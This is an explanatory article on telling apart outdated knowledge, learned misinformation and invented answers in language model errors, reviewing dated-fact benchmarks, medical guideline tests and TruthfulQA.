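# Telling outdated knowledge from learned misinformation in language model errors

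## How a false answer can be outdated, misinformed or invented

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People constantly ask them factual questions, and some of the answers are false. Researchers tend to call any fluent falsehood a hallucination, but these errors have quite different causes, and the fix depends on the cause.

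When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Meta's model Llama 2 answered Wolf, who had left office; the governor was Shapiro (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, 2026). *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb, when he improved an existing device. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which GPT-NeoX, an older open model, had to name the head of the Italian insurer Assicurazioni Generali. It gave Antonio De Lorenzo, Simone Gambarini and Enrico Zanetti, but the chief executive was Philippe Donnet.

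These errors look the same to a reader, since each gives a plausible name without any qualification. Wolf had been governor, so his name is a stale answer, one that was once correct, or the accepted view, but no longer is. Edison's light bulb is absorbed misinformation, a claim that was already false when people wrote it down and that the model repeats because its training text contained it. The Generali names appear to be a fabricated answer, one that matches neither an earlier truth nor a false claim in circulation, but we can't be certain because some obscure page may once have made the same mistake.

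### What a model has to go on

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run it over a vast body of text and keep adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The model picks up knowledge as a by-product, because to predict the word after "the capital of France is", its weights have to encode something about Paris. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on sample questions with good answers and on human ratings of its replies. The model learns most of its facts in pretraining. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned new facts poorly during fine-tuning and hallucinated more as they learned them.

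A model's weights contain no list of facts with dates and sources attached, and they don't change after training. Every model therefore has a training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Its knowledge of a given source may best match a version from before the stated cutoff, and the date of that version is its effective cutoff for that source. Telling a model today's date doesn't help much. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), prompts that announced a different year changed the year that models stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year that their verb tenses implied in only 1.7%.

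Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model to answer from. An error can then come from the model's weights or from a fetched document.

### Truth with a date attached

"Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" has a different correct answer for different dates. Elbadry and colleagues write a fact as a pair φ = (e, r), an entity and a relation, such as the United States and head of government. Its answer history is the dated list of all correct answers, each holder with a start and an end. The correct answer at time t, or a*(φ, t), is whoever's interval contains t. If τ is a model's training cutoff, the fact is a drifted fact for that model when

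a*(φ, τ) ≠ a*(φ, now).

Drift depends on both the fact and the model's cutoff, so the same fact can have drifted for an old model and not for a newer one. A fact can drift whether or not the model ever learned the answer that was correct at τ.

Suppose coach A led a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from then on, and someone asks in 2026 who the coach is. A model with a 2022 cutoff that names B gives the answer that was correct when its training text ended. Llama 2's answer "Wolf" is an error of this sort, since the model's cutoff was September 2022. A model with a 2024 cutoff was trained on text that covers C's arrival, but it may still name B because older text outweighed newer text. Llama 2 also made this second kind of outdated error when it named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp.

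A false answer can have more than one cause. Llama 2 named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. He had left the club before the model's training cutoff, and the coach changed again after it. Newer training text would include the new coach's name, but the model might still not use it.

A model can give an older answer even when its training text contained the newer one. The usual explanation is that the older answer appeared more often. Text about an office holder accumulates for years, while a successor starts with none, and people correct old web pages slowly if at all. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) offers this "temporal inertia" as a hypothesis for a drop in accuracy on the latest facts. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar drop and gives a similar reason. The two papers disagree about the longer trend, since the first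 found that models generally captured recent information better than old. Neither linked the errors to actual document counts.

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) pointed out that training generally ignores the dates of documents. "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" then appear as conflicting claims, and the model can end up with low confidence in both. *Set the Clock* (2024) tried to align Llama 2's answers to 2021, which its training text should have covered entirely, and to 2022, which it covered in part. This is only worth trying if the model's weights hold newer facts that it does not give by default.

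### Falsehoods that were never true

Developers collect training text automatically and on a huge scale, so it includes fake news and rumours. Huang and colleagues add that larger models memorise more of their training text, which helps when the text is good but does harm when it is bad. An imitative falsehood is a false answer that training rewards because people often write it. The term comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

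*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, divides the training text X into a correct part X_t and an incorrect part X_f. In the simplest case, an item appears only in X_f, so the model has nothing to learn the right answer from. Popular myths are more complicated because the training text also contains corrections, such as the many pages explaining that Edison did not invent the light bulb. The model's answer then depends on how often the myth and its correction each appear, and on the effect of later fine-tuning.

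*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads models to invent some false answers even when the training text contains no errors. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

The proof compares producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that can produce valid statements can also judge them, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. A model that judges badly must therefore also produce false statements, at a rate roughly at least twice its rate of misjudgements, less some correction terms. Birthdays are especially hard to judge because nothing about a person predicts the date, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right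 one. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests encourage guessing. They award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has the higher expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

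An invented answer does not prove that the model lacks the right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates confabulation, where the model stays wrong under any change of settings or prompt, from "semantic illusion", where it has the relevant information and can answer correctly when the prompt is rephrased or even repeated. This test is useful, but it does not distinguish invented answers from misinformed or outdated ones. A model would also keep repeating a firmly learned myth when the question is rephrased, or keep naming a governor who left office after its training cutoff.

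Errors can also come from outside the model's weights, as when a search tool fetches a false page and the model repeats it. This risk is highest in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that a search returns mostly unreliable ones. The fetched page may also be out of date, so that the model gives a stale answer when it might have answered correctly without searching.

### Four questions

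A record of the correct answers over time shows whether a false answer was ever correct, and comparing that record with the model's training cutoff date shows whether it was correct at the cutoff. Searching documents from before the cutoff can show whether false text stating the answer already existed. Rerunning the question with search turned off shows whether the model still gives the same answer.

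| Cause | Ever correct? | Correct at the cutoff? | False text before the cutoff? | Persists with search off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale: fact changed after the cutoff | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Stale: older text outweighed newer | Yes | No | Possible | Yes |
| Absorbed misinformation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fabricated answer | No | No | No | Often, though details may vary |
| False text from a search | Usually not | Usually not | Irrelevant | No, unless the weights hold the claim too |

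The evidence will usually be less clear-cut than the table. After Dynabook changed owners, some people surely went on writing that Toshiba owned it, which was already false when they wrote it. A model that answers "Toshiba" may have learned this from text that was true when it was written, from text that was already false, or, most likely, from both.

The column on false text is also lopsided, because finding an old page with the same error shows that the model could have learned the error there, but finding none proves little unless somebody has searched the whole training text. Elbadry and colleagues give a similar warning about their category for answers that match no recorded holder, since the record may have gaps or the matching may have missed an alternative name.

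### Cases that do not sort cleanly

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts from allergy-prone children until the age of three. A 2015 trial found that feeding peanut to such infants early sharply cut the rate of allergy, and the advice was reversed. A model that repeats the old guidance when asked what doctors recommend is giving an outdated answer, because that answer was once correct. If the question was whether avoiding peanuts prevents allergy, the same answer is misinformed rather than outdated, because it was already false in 2000.

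Superseded consensus is a view that experts once accepted on the evidence and later revised, so it was believed but perhaps never true. It counts as stale here because the definition includes "the accepted view". Calling it misinformation would group a guideline written in good faith with a hoax, and newer text is the remedy for the guideline anyway. This classification requires someone to say when a view became accepted and when it stopped being accepted. Experts rarely all change their minds in the same year, so the label is a judgement call for dates in between.

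A retraction changes a paper's standing on a particular date, but it doesn't change the facts the paper was about. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a study that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and in 2010 the journal retracted it. The link never became the accepted view, so a model that asserts it has learned misinformation. A model that describes the paper as still in good standing gives an outdated answer, and one reply can easily contain both errors. If textbooks had accepted the link before the retraction, a model that asserted it now would be repeating superseded consensus instead of misinformation.

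Errors are harder to classify when a rumour repeats something that was true of an earlier event. Suppose a dam failed in a flood in 2019, and people shared the old reports as new during another flood in 2023. A model then states that the dam failed in 2023. If its training cutoff was in 2022, it cannot have learned the rumour and has attached an old fact to a new event. If its cutoff was in 2024, the true and false reports may share whole sentences, so nobody can tell from the answer which of them the model learned it from without access to the training text. If the question leaves out the year, even the definition of the error becomes unclear, because "the dam failed" was once correct.

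A false claim can later come true. Suppose a rumour spreads in March that a chief executive has resigned, a model learns it from training text that ends in June, and the executive really does resign in November. The model's answer is false in October and correct in December, though its weights have not changed, so a test in December will score it as a success. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* similarly notes that an answer that appears correct may still come from fabrication. A tester can reveal the error with a dated question, such as who ran the company in May. If the training text runs past November, though, it contains both the rumour and the news, and a correct answer could have come from either.

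### How surveys draw the lines

Surveys of hallucination recognise most of these causes but group them differently. Huang and colleagues divide the errors that come from data into three groups. The first is misinformation and bias, which includes the Edison myth. The second is the "knowledge boundary", which covers rare facts, recent facts and material left out of training because of copyright. The third comes from poor fine-tuning data, such as examples that introduce facts the model did not learn in pretraining. The boundary group mixes outdated answers with invented ones. Its example for recent facts is an answer announcing Michelle Obama's candidacy for the 2024 Democratic nomination. She never declared one, so the answer is an invention about a period after the cutoff, not outdated knowledge. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists much the same causes, namely imitative falsehoods,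 outdated knowledge and rare facts.

Wang and colleagues sort causes of error by whether they arise in the model, in retrieval, or while the model is generating text. They list outdated information under the model but misinformation only under retrieval, so a myth that the model learned in training has no obvious place. Their example of an outdated answer is also odd, because the answer was true as of the date it gave. ChatGPT replied that, as of its last update in September 2021, Russia had not attacked Kyiv.

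Other schemes classify errors by how they appear in the output, regardless of cause. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same label, "incorrect facts", to the claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from space and that Thomas Edison invented the internet. Many people repeat the first claim but hardly anyone repeats the second, so the two errors probably have different sources.

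In *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) draw the distinction closest to the one between outdated and misinformed answers. They give two reasons why a retrieved document or a user's statement might contradict the model's memory. In temporal misalignment, the memory is outdated and the document is right. In misinformation pollution, the document is false and the memory may well be right. The model should therefore rely on the document in the first case but not in the second, and they attribute the failure of current remedies to not telling the two apart. A model that always trusts the document will repeat planted falsehoods, while one that always trusts its memory will keep giving outdated answers.

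"Pollution" in this sense means false text in the model's context when it answers, not false text in its training data, so the pair does not match the distinction between stale answers and absorbed misinformation. Whether a model has absorbed a myth or learned a fact that is now outdated, its memory is wrong and it should rely on a reliable page instead. The difference between these two causes matters when someone has to decide whether newer training text would help, or when the page itself may be repeating the myth.

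### Why guessing comes first

Before asking whether an error comes from outdated knowledge or learned misinformation, an investigator needs to know how readily the model invents answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models, publishes a rough measure of this. Its test, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, gives each model 3,000 open questions and no tools, so the model has to answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

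The rate varies widely between models. In late October 2026, it was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next models had higher rates, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

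These rates are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right, so its 11% rate on the remaining 42% means fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm's net score of 48 (correct answers minus wrong ones) and the 50% rate imply about 65 right and 17 wrong answers per 100. The formula counts outdated and misinformed answers as well as guesses, so the rate is better read as an upper limit on fabrication.

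Guessing complicates diagnosis because a guess can match an answer that used to be true. A model that doesn't know the name of a team's current coach is likely to produce a name that often appears near the team's in print, and former coaches top that list. The guess then looks like outdated knowledge. If a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, an investigator has to estimate how often guessing alone would produce a former coach's name before treating a match as evidence of outdated knowledge.

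## Tests that match answers to dated records

The simplest way to check whether a wrong answer is outdated is to look up whether it was ever right. A researcher lists the correct answers to a question over time, asks the model the question, and checks which answer on the list, if any, the model gave.

Among the early tests, TimeQA (2021) took dated facts from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, and asked for the answer at a stated time. TempLAMA turned similar facts into sentences with a blank to fill, and StreamingQA (2022) drew its questions from news articles. Elbadry and colleagues point out that TempLAMA and StreamingQA store an answer for each question but not the full list of answers that have been correct over time. A tester can therefore mark a reply wrong without learning whether it used to be right.

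### Five kinds of answer

Elbadry and colleagues used Wikidata as it stood in April 2026 to compile full histories for 1,342 facts of four types: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They wrote 3,511 questions from these histories, each about one year between 2010 and 2026. They kept only years in which one holder had the position from January to December, so each question has a single right answer.

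These tests sort a reply by whether the fact has changed since the model's training cutoff and by who the model names. For example, the team from earlier had coach A until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C since then, and the question is about 2026.

| Model's cutoff | Model names | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | Stable-correct |
| 2024 | A or B | Anachronism |
| 2022 | B | Obsolete-current |
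| 2022 | A | Stale-recall |
| 2022 | D, whom the history does not list | Confabulation |

Of the errors, only the "obsolete-current" answer was still right at the cutoff.

A program matches replies to the recorded names, ignoring capitals, accents and punctuation. It looks for the full name, then for its distinctive words, then for the surname alone, and then for looser matches. If a reply could fit two holders, the program counts it as fitting neither. These rules are sensible, but they can count a guess as stale because it happens to share a former coach's surname, or count a real coach's name as a confabulation because the spelling is unusual.

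Most wrong answers about drifted facts did not match any earlier holder on record. For Llama 2, 355 of 1,219 such errors (29%) named an earlier holder, compared with 48% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. All six models in the study are small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may well guess less. The largest category, which the analysis leaves aside, contains the remaining wrong answers about facts that had not drifted. It includes 1,611 of Llama 2's 3,511 answers and 2,682 of Qwen's.

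In this scheme, the label "confabulation" can cover other kinds of error. Llama 2 named Bilić as the 2026 coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva, when the coach was Jelavić. The answer counts as a confabulation because Bilić isn't in the club's recorded history, and perhaps the model did make it up. But if a sports site had once wrongly reported that Bilić had taken the job, the answer would be absorbed misinformation. If he had filled in for a few weeks and no Wikidata editor had noted it, the answer would be stale. Distinguishing these possibilities requires both a list of true answers and a list of false answers that were in circulation, and Elbadry and colleagues did not have the second. Their main aim was to train a detector that identifies drift from a model's hidden states. Rough labels may be good enough for that, but they are less useful for diagnosing a single answer.

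A match is better evidence than a failure to match, but it isn't proof, because a guess can happen to name a former coach. The method needs a baseline to compare the matches with.

### Changed facts beside unchanged and new ones

*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorts facts by comparing three snapshots of Wikidata and Wikipedia, from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. The middle date stands in for the cutoff of popular models. A "stable" fact is the same in all three snapshots. An "evolved" fact was recorded in 2021 and has changed since. An "uncharted" fact first appears after January 2024, so it should not be in the model's training data.

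Two small open models answered from memory. The figures are percentages of simple questions, those that need only one fact.

| Model | Stable: right | Evolved: current answer | Evolved: outdated answer | Uncharted: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6 | 7.0 | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 5.8 | 14.1 | 10.0 |

On evolved facts, both models gave the outdated answer about two and a half times as often as the current one. But on at least three-quarters of the questions, their replies matched neither answer, and EvoWiki has no category for such replies.

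The last column is odd because it shows a model correctly answering a tenth of the questions about facts that appeared after its training text ended. Some of these answers are probably lucky or educated guesses. Others may concern facts that aren't new, since Tang and colleagues admit that a fresh Wikidata entry can record an old fact. Any answer history that relies on edit dates has this problem, because editors can add a fact well after it became true.

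The models also did worse on evolved facts than on uncharted ones. If they had merely lacked the current answer, they should have guessed it about equally often in both groups. The evolved facts even concern more popular people, judging by page views, and questions about popular people are usually easier. A model that has learned an old answer probably gives it instead of guessing.

A tester first has to know which questions have answers that can change. The chemical symbol for gold doesn't change, so a wrong answer about it can't be outdated. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) present RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions rated on a twelve-step scale, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that should never change. For 1,121 of the questions, the rating depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several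 times a day during the Games but doesn't change between them.

The ratings are approximate. Llama 3.3 rated each question 13 times, and the most common rating was used. Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, and their majority verdict agreed with the model's in 76% of cases. When Piryani and colleagues asked six other models to rate the questions, the best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, matched the assigned step 52% of the time and came within one step 79% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be disagreements with Llama 3.3 rather than errors. Still, a chatbot that had to decide which of its answers might be out of date would often misjudge how soon they expire. A rating of "never" also would not settle a case like the peanut advice, where experts changed their minds although the biology stayed the same.

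### Models that have the new answer and give the old one

A model that gives an outdated answer has often learned the newer one too. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts that changed within the period covered by their training text. Its test, evolveQA, draws on dated updates from the cloud services AWS and Azure and from the World Health Organization. The models often picked the current answer from a list of options, but often gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves.

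A model can pass a multiple-choice test and fail the same questions when it has to reply freely. Multiple choice shows whether the current answer is anywhere in the weights, but users see free replies, so a tester who uses only multiple choice will probably underestimate how often people receive stale answers.

Phan and Nguyen (2026) study the same problem in *ViAdminShift* with a much cleaner set of facts. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and urban wards with 3,321 larger ones. Thousands of facts changed on the same day, and official tables give the new answer for each. Phan and Nguyen generated 7,995 test items from these tables, about 5,000 of which also store the answer from before the reform.

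The design's best feature is its controls, which are places the reform left alone. The items fall into four groups, according to whether the province changed and whether the commune or ward did. Ngọc Long kept its name but moved from Hà Giang province to Tuyên Quang, while Mù Cả, in Lai Châu province, did not change. A model that puts Mù Cả in the wrong province can't be giving an outdated answer, because the old and new answers are the same. If a model gets places like Mù Cả wrong as often as places like Ngọc Long, its problem is with Vietnamese geography in general. Some earlier tests compared changed facts with unrelated stable ones, which might be easier or better known for other reasons. In this test, the changed and unchanged places come from the same official tables and differ mainly in how the reform affected them.

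Phan and Nguyen probed 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned about the reform. Fourteen of those 20 hardly used that knowledge when asked a plain question about an old address, giving the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that rate to as much as 100%.

Where the date appears also matters. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. With step-by-step reasoning off, ten of twelve models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. Seven of eight models never did this when reasoning was on and the question included an "as of" date. The two conditions differ in more than the date's position, but for most models a date in the question worked better than the same date in the system prompt.

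The wording of the questions may explain part of this. They quote old addresses, and a person who hears an old address might reasonably answer according to the old boundaries. The follow-up left the province out of the address, which weakens that cue but doesn't remove it, since the commune and district names are old too. A dated question makes clear which boundaries the user means, so some of the improvement may come from a clearer question and not from better recall. Results for office holders, where the wording gives no such cue, are more modest. Phan and Nguyen cite work by Hossain and colleagues (2026) on four models that had only been pretrained. In 4.1–10.3% of the changes tested, these models favoured the earlier holder over a later one that they could still produce.

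Even after that adjustment, an outdated answer is weak evidence about what was in a model's training data. The fourteen models had already learned about the reform, so more text about it might not have changed their answers much.

An old law or regulation stays correct for the period it covered. An importer who disputes a duty charged in 2015 needs the 2015 rate, not today's. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built 3,050 questions from 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Each amendment states what it replaces and from what date, so the answer history comes from lawmakers rather than from volunteers who may forget an entry. If a question depends on one date, a reply with the right rate but the wrong date scores zero. The best of nine models averaged 68.5%. When the prompt contained a version of the rule that didn't apply on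 the date in question, the best score for noticing this was 26.7%.

### Outdated or merely wrong: medical guidelines

Medical guidelines make good test material because professional societies reissue them every few years with the date on the cover. They also extend the method from names and places to expert consensus that has since been replaced. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 candidate articles and used a language model to link successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. The model then searched each pair for changed recommendations, and a second, stricter pass removed any that weren't direct replacements. The remaining 721 changes each became a question in TempoMed-Bench.

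Each question describes a patient, names the guideline and its year, and asks what the guideline recommends. The five options are the current recommendation, the outdated one from the earlier version, two neutral wrong options (plausible treatments or tests that neither version recommends), and "I don't know". Every model answered each question three times with the options in a different order, because models tend to pick options in certain positions.

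The neutral options are what make this test useful for diagnosis. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time, the outdated one 15.05% of the time and the two neutral ones 2.87% of the time between them. (The rest were invalid replies or "I don't know".) The outdated share of its wrong choices is therefore

15.05 / (15.05 + 2.87) = 15.05 / 17.92 ≈ 84%.

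Only one of the three wrong options is outdated, so a model that picked among them at random would score 33%. For Llama 3.1 8B the same sum gives

25.29 / (25.29 + 14.01) = 25.29 / 39.30 ≈ 64%.

The neutral options also allow a rough correction for guessing. Suppose a guess is equally likely to land on any of the three wrong options. GPT-5 chose each neutral option about 1.4% of the time on average, so guessing would account for about 1.4 points of the 15.05% rate at which it chose the outdated option. The remaining 13.6 points make up 76% of its wrong choices. Llama 3.1 chose each neutral option 7% of the time, and the same correction leaves 47% of its wrong choices unexplained by guessing.

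| Model | Chose outdated option | Chose a neutral option | Outdated share of wrong choices | Share left after allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.85% | 3.06% | 85% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 15.05% | 2.87% | 84% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.29% | 14.01% | 64% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.65% | 18.82% | 55% | 32% |

These four include the highest and lowest outdated shares among the 14 models that Guan and colleagues tested, so the share was well above 33% for all 14. The larger OpenAI models made fewer mistakes than the small models, but a larger share of their mistakes was outdated. That makes sense if a model with more medical knowledge rarely chooses a treatment that nobody recommends, but can still confuse two that doctors did recommend.

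The corrected figures may still be too high, because a language model invented the neutral options, whereas the outdated option is a recommendation that a professional society once published. Someone who had never read either guideline but recognised standard practice would tend to choose the outdated option, and the calculation would count that as outdated knowledge. The test also doesn't measure learned misinformation. No option was included for being a popular health myth, so a model that had learned one would usually have no chance to select it.

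Guan and colleagues also sorted the scores by the year of the current guideline. Accuracy fell in roughly a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. If the cutoff were the main problem, accuracy should have held steady for guidelines from before it and then dropped. The researchers suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, while older ones have had years to gather citations.

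A model seems to learn a guideline from several years before its cutoff better than one from the final year, even though it could have read both. The cutoff date is then a poor guide to what a model has learned, which matters when separating facts that changed after the cutoff from facts whose older version outweighed the newer one. Judging answers by what was correct at the cutoff can also be harsh when a guideline had only just appeared. A small drop in accuracy could have escaped notice, though, because the current guidelines span 19 years, with about 38 questions a year.

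Another result counts against the explanation that the models simply rely on older medical knowledge. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question to that of the earlier guideline, so that the outdated option became the right answer, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. The models were much worse at recalling the old recommendation on request than the new one.

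In a third experiment, Guan and colleagues took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked each model whether it agreed with each version's recommendation as of every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that dated both versions correctly would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so for 3.6% of the guidelines, and for 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. Llama 3.1 never switched in the right year. A model that picks an outdated option may therefore have learned both versions but fail to match each to the right years. Newer text alone might not fix that, and giving the models tools to search for the guidelines brought only limited gains.

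Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, reached a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. They used reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies and updates its verdicts as new trials appear. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, the verdict had changed for 512. In 2011, for example, reviewers wanted better studies before saying whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk. Eight models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and they gave the outdated label 32.0% to 40.6% of the time.

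Vladika and colleagues take this as a sign that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. But with only three labels, random guessing would produce the outdated one 33% of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would do so 46% of the time, more than any of the eight, because that was the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions. Their second measure compares how well each model's answers fit the old and new verdicts. Six models fitted the old ones slightly better and two the new ones, and the biggest gap, for Llama 3.3, was in favour of the new. Without neutral wrong options, it's hard to see outdated knowledge in these numbers. Vladika and colleagues have better evidence in the models' written explanations, which often cited reviews that were many years old.

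They also found a decline by year, across a larger set of 16,501 reviews. The models' average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before. The training cutoffs were in 2023, so they can't explain a decline that began six years earlier. This agrees with the guideline results, though it comes from a different source and kind of question. The decline probably means that models know less about recent medicine and have to guess. It isn't evidence of stale answers, because Cochrane had never updated 12,122 of those reviews, so most of the questions had no older verdict for the models to repeat.

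### How a test of recent knowledge becomes a test of memory

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) shows how quickly newer training text can make a test unreliable. Researchers had been using FreshQA, a fixed set of 600 questions whose answers can change, to test how well models find current information online. When Zhang and colleagues ran it without internet access, Google's Gemini 3 Pro still got 74.3% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 72.2%. Even on the 154 questions whose answers change fastest, both scored about 47%.

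The questions had stayed the same, but newer training text included their answers. Many of the answers also change slowly or predictably, so a model with a recent cutoff can remember the current answer or work it out. A high score on such a test no longer shows that a model can search. Reusing old questions can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. If a tester uses a two-year-old list of "recently changed" facts, they may blame a newer model's error on its cutoff even though its training text covered the change. The answers need updating too, or the test will mark current answers as wrong.

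Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by writing questions from recent news, and they plan to replace the questions every quarter. A model drafts each question from several articles about one event, and a person checks some of the questions. Without the internet, Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.5% on 200 checked questions about November and December 2025, far below their FreshQA scores but well above zero. One question was which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock that drug smugglers allegedly used. Many models correctly inferred from the CIA's history of covert operations that it was responsible.

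These questions are of little use for studying stale answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose events whose details would not change. The model has no earlier answer to repeat, so a wrong answer given without internet access is almost certainly a guess. Questions about fresh news can therefore measure how readily the model guesses, which makes them a useful addition to questions about changed facts. The questions from late 2025 will soon be useless for this purpose, if they aren't already, because newer models train on text that covers those months.

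## Tests built on common misconceptions

Testers look for popular myths in a model's answers by collecting claims that many people wrongly believe and checking whether the model repeats them. A dated record can't identify these myths, though it can show that an answer used to be right.

### How researchers built TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of this kind. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. Each question comes with lists of true and false answers and a source for the true ones.

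TruthfulQA contains two batches of questions. For the first, the researchers tested questions on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by replying "No comment" every time. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. A person with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 87% of the time. For the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the figures were 58% and 21%.

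### Why better imitation could mean more falsehoods

When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. It hadn't learned multiplication well enough from its training text, and a larger model, which predicts text better, should make fewer such mistakes. But if people usually answer a question with a popular myth, the myth is the best prediction of what comes next, so a larger model should repeat it more often. Lin and colleagues called this "inverse scaling" and warned that making models bigger would not fix such errors.

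Their results matched the prediction. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror. A larger one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would get seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where most scored below chance. Scoring below chance is better evidence of learned myths than a low score alone, because a model guessing at random would score at chance.

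For the first batch, Lin and colleagues kept only questions that the largest GPT-3 tended to get wrong, which would make that model look worse than smaller ones even if size had no effect. But GPT-Neo/J showed a similar trend, and the questions had not been filtered against it. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these control questions, so the form of the questions did not explain the trend. Rewording the original questions also made little difference.

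However, better imitation leads to more falsehoods only when the prompt resembles the places where people repeat the myth. Training text also contains corrections, and a good imitator should learn which kinds of pages contain myths and which contain corrections. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged truthfulness changed GPT-3's truthfulness score considerably, so the model could produce both kinds of answer.

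### What happened to the trend

The trend does not seem to have lasted in chatbots. In a related test, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) found that going from 8 billion to about 70 billion weights generally improved the answers of three model families (*How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*). Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only 18% of questions wrongly on a corrected version of TruthfulQA (*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*). Current models come close to the human score on a newer version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026).

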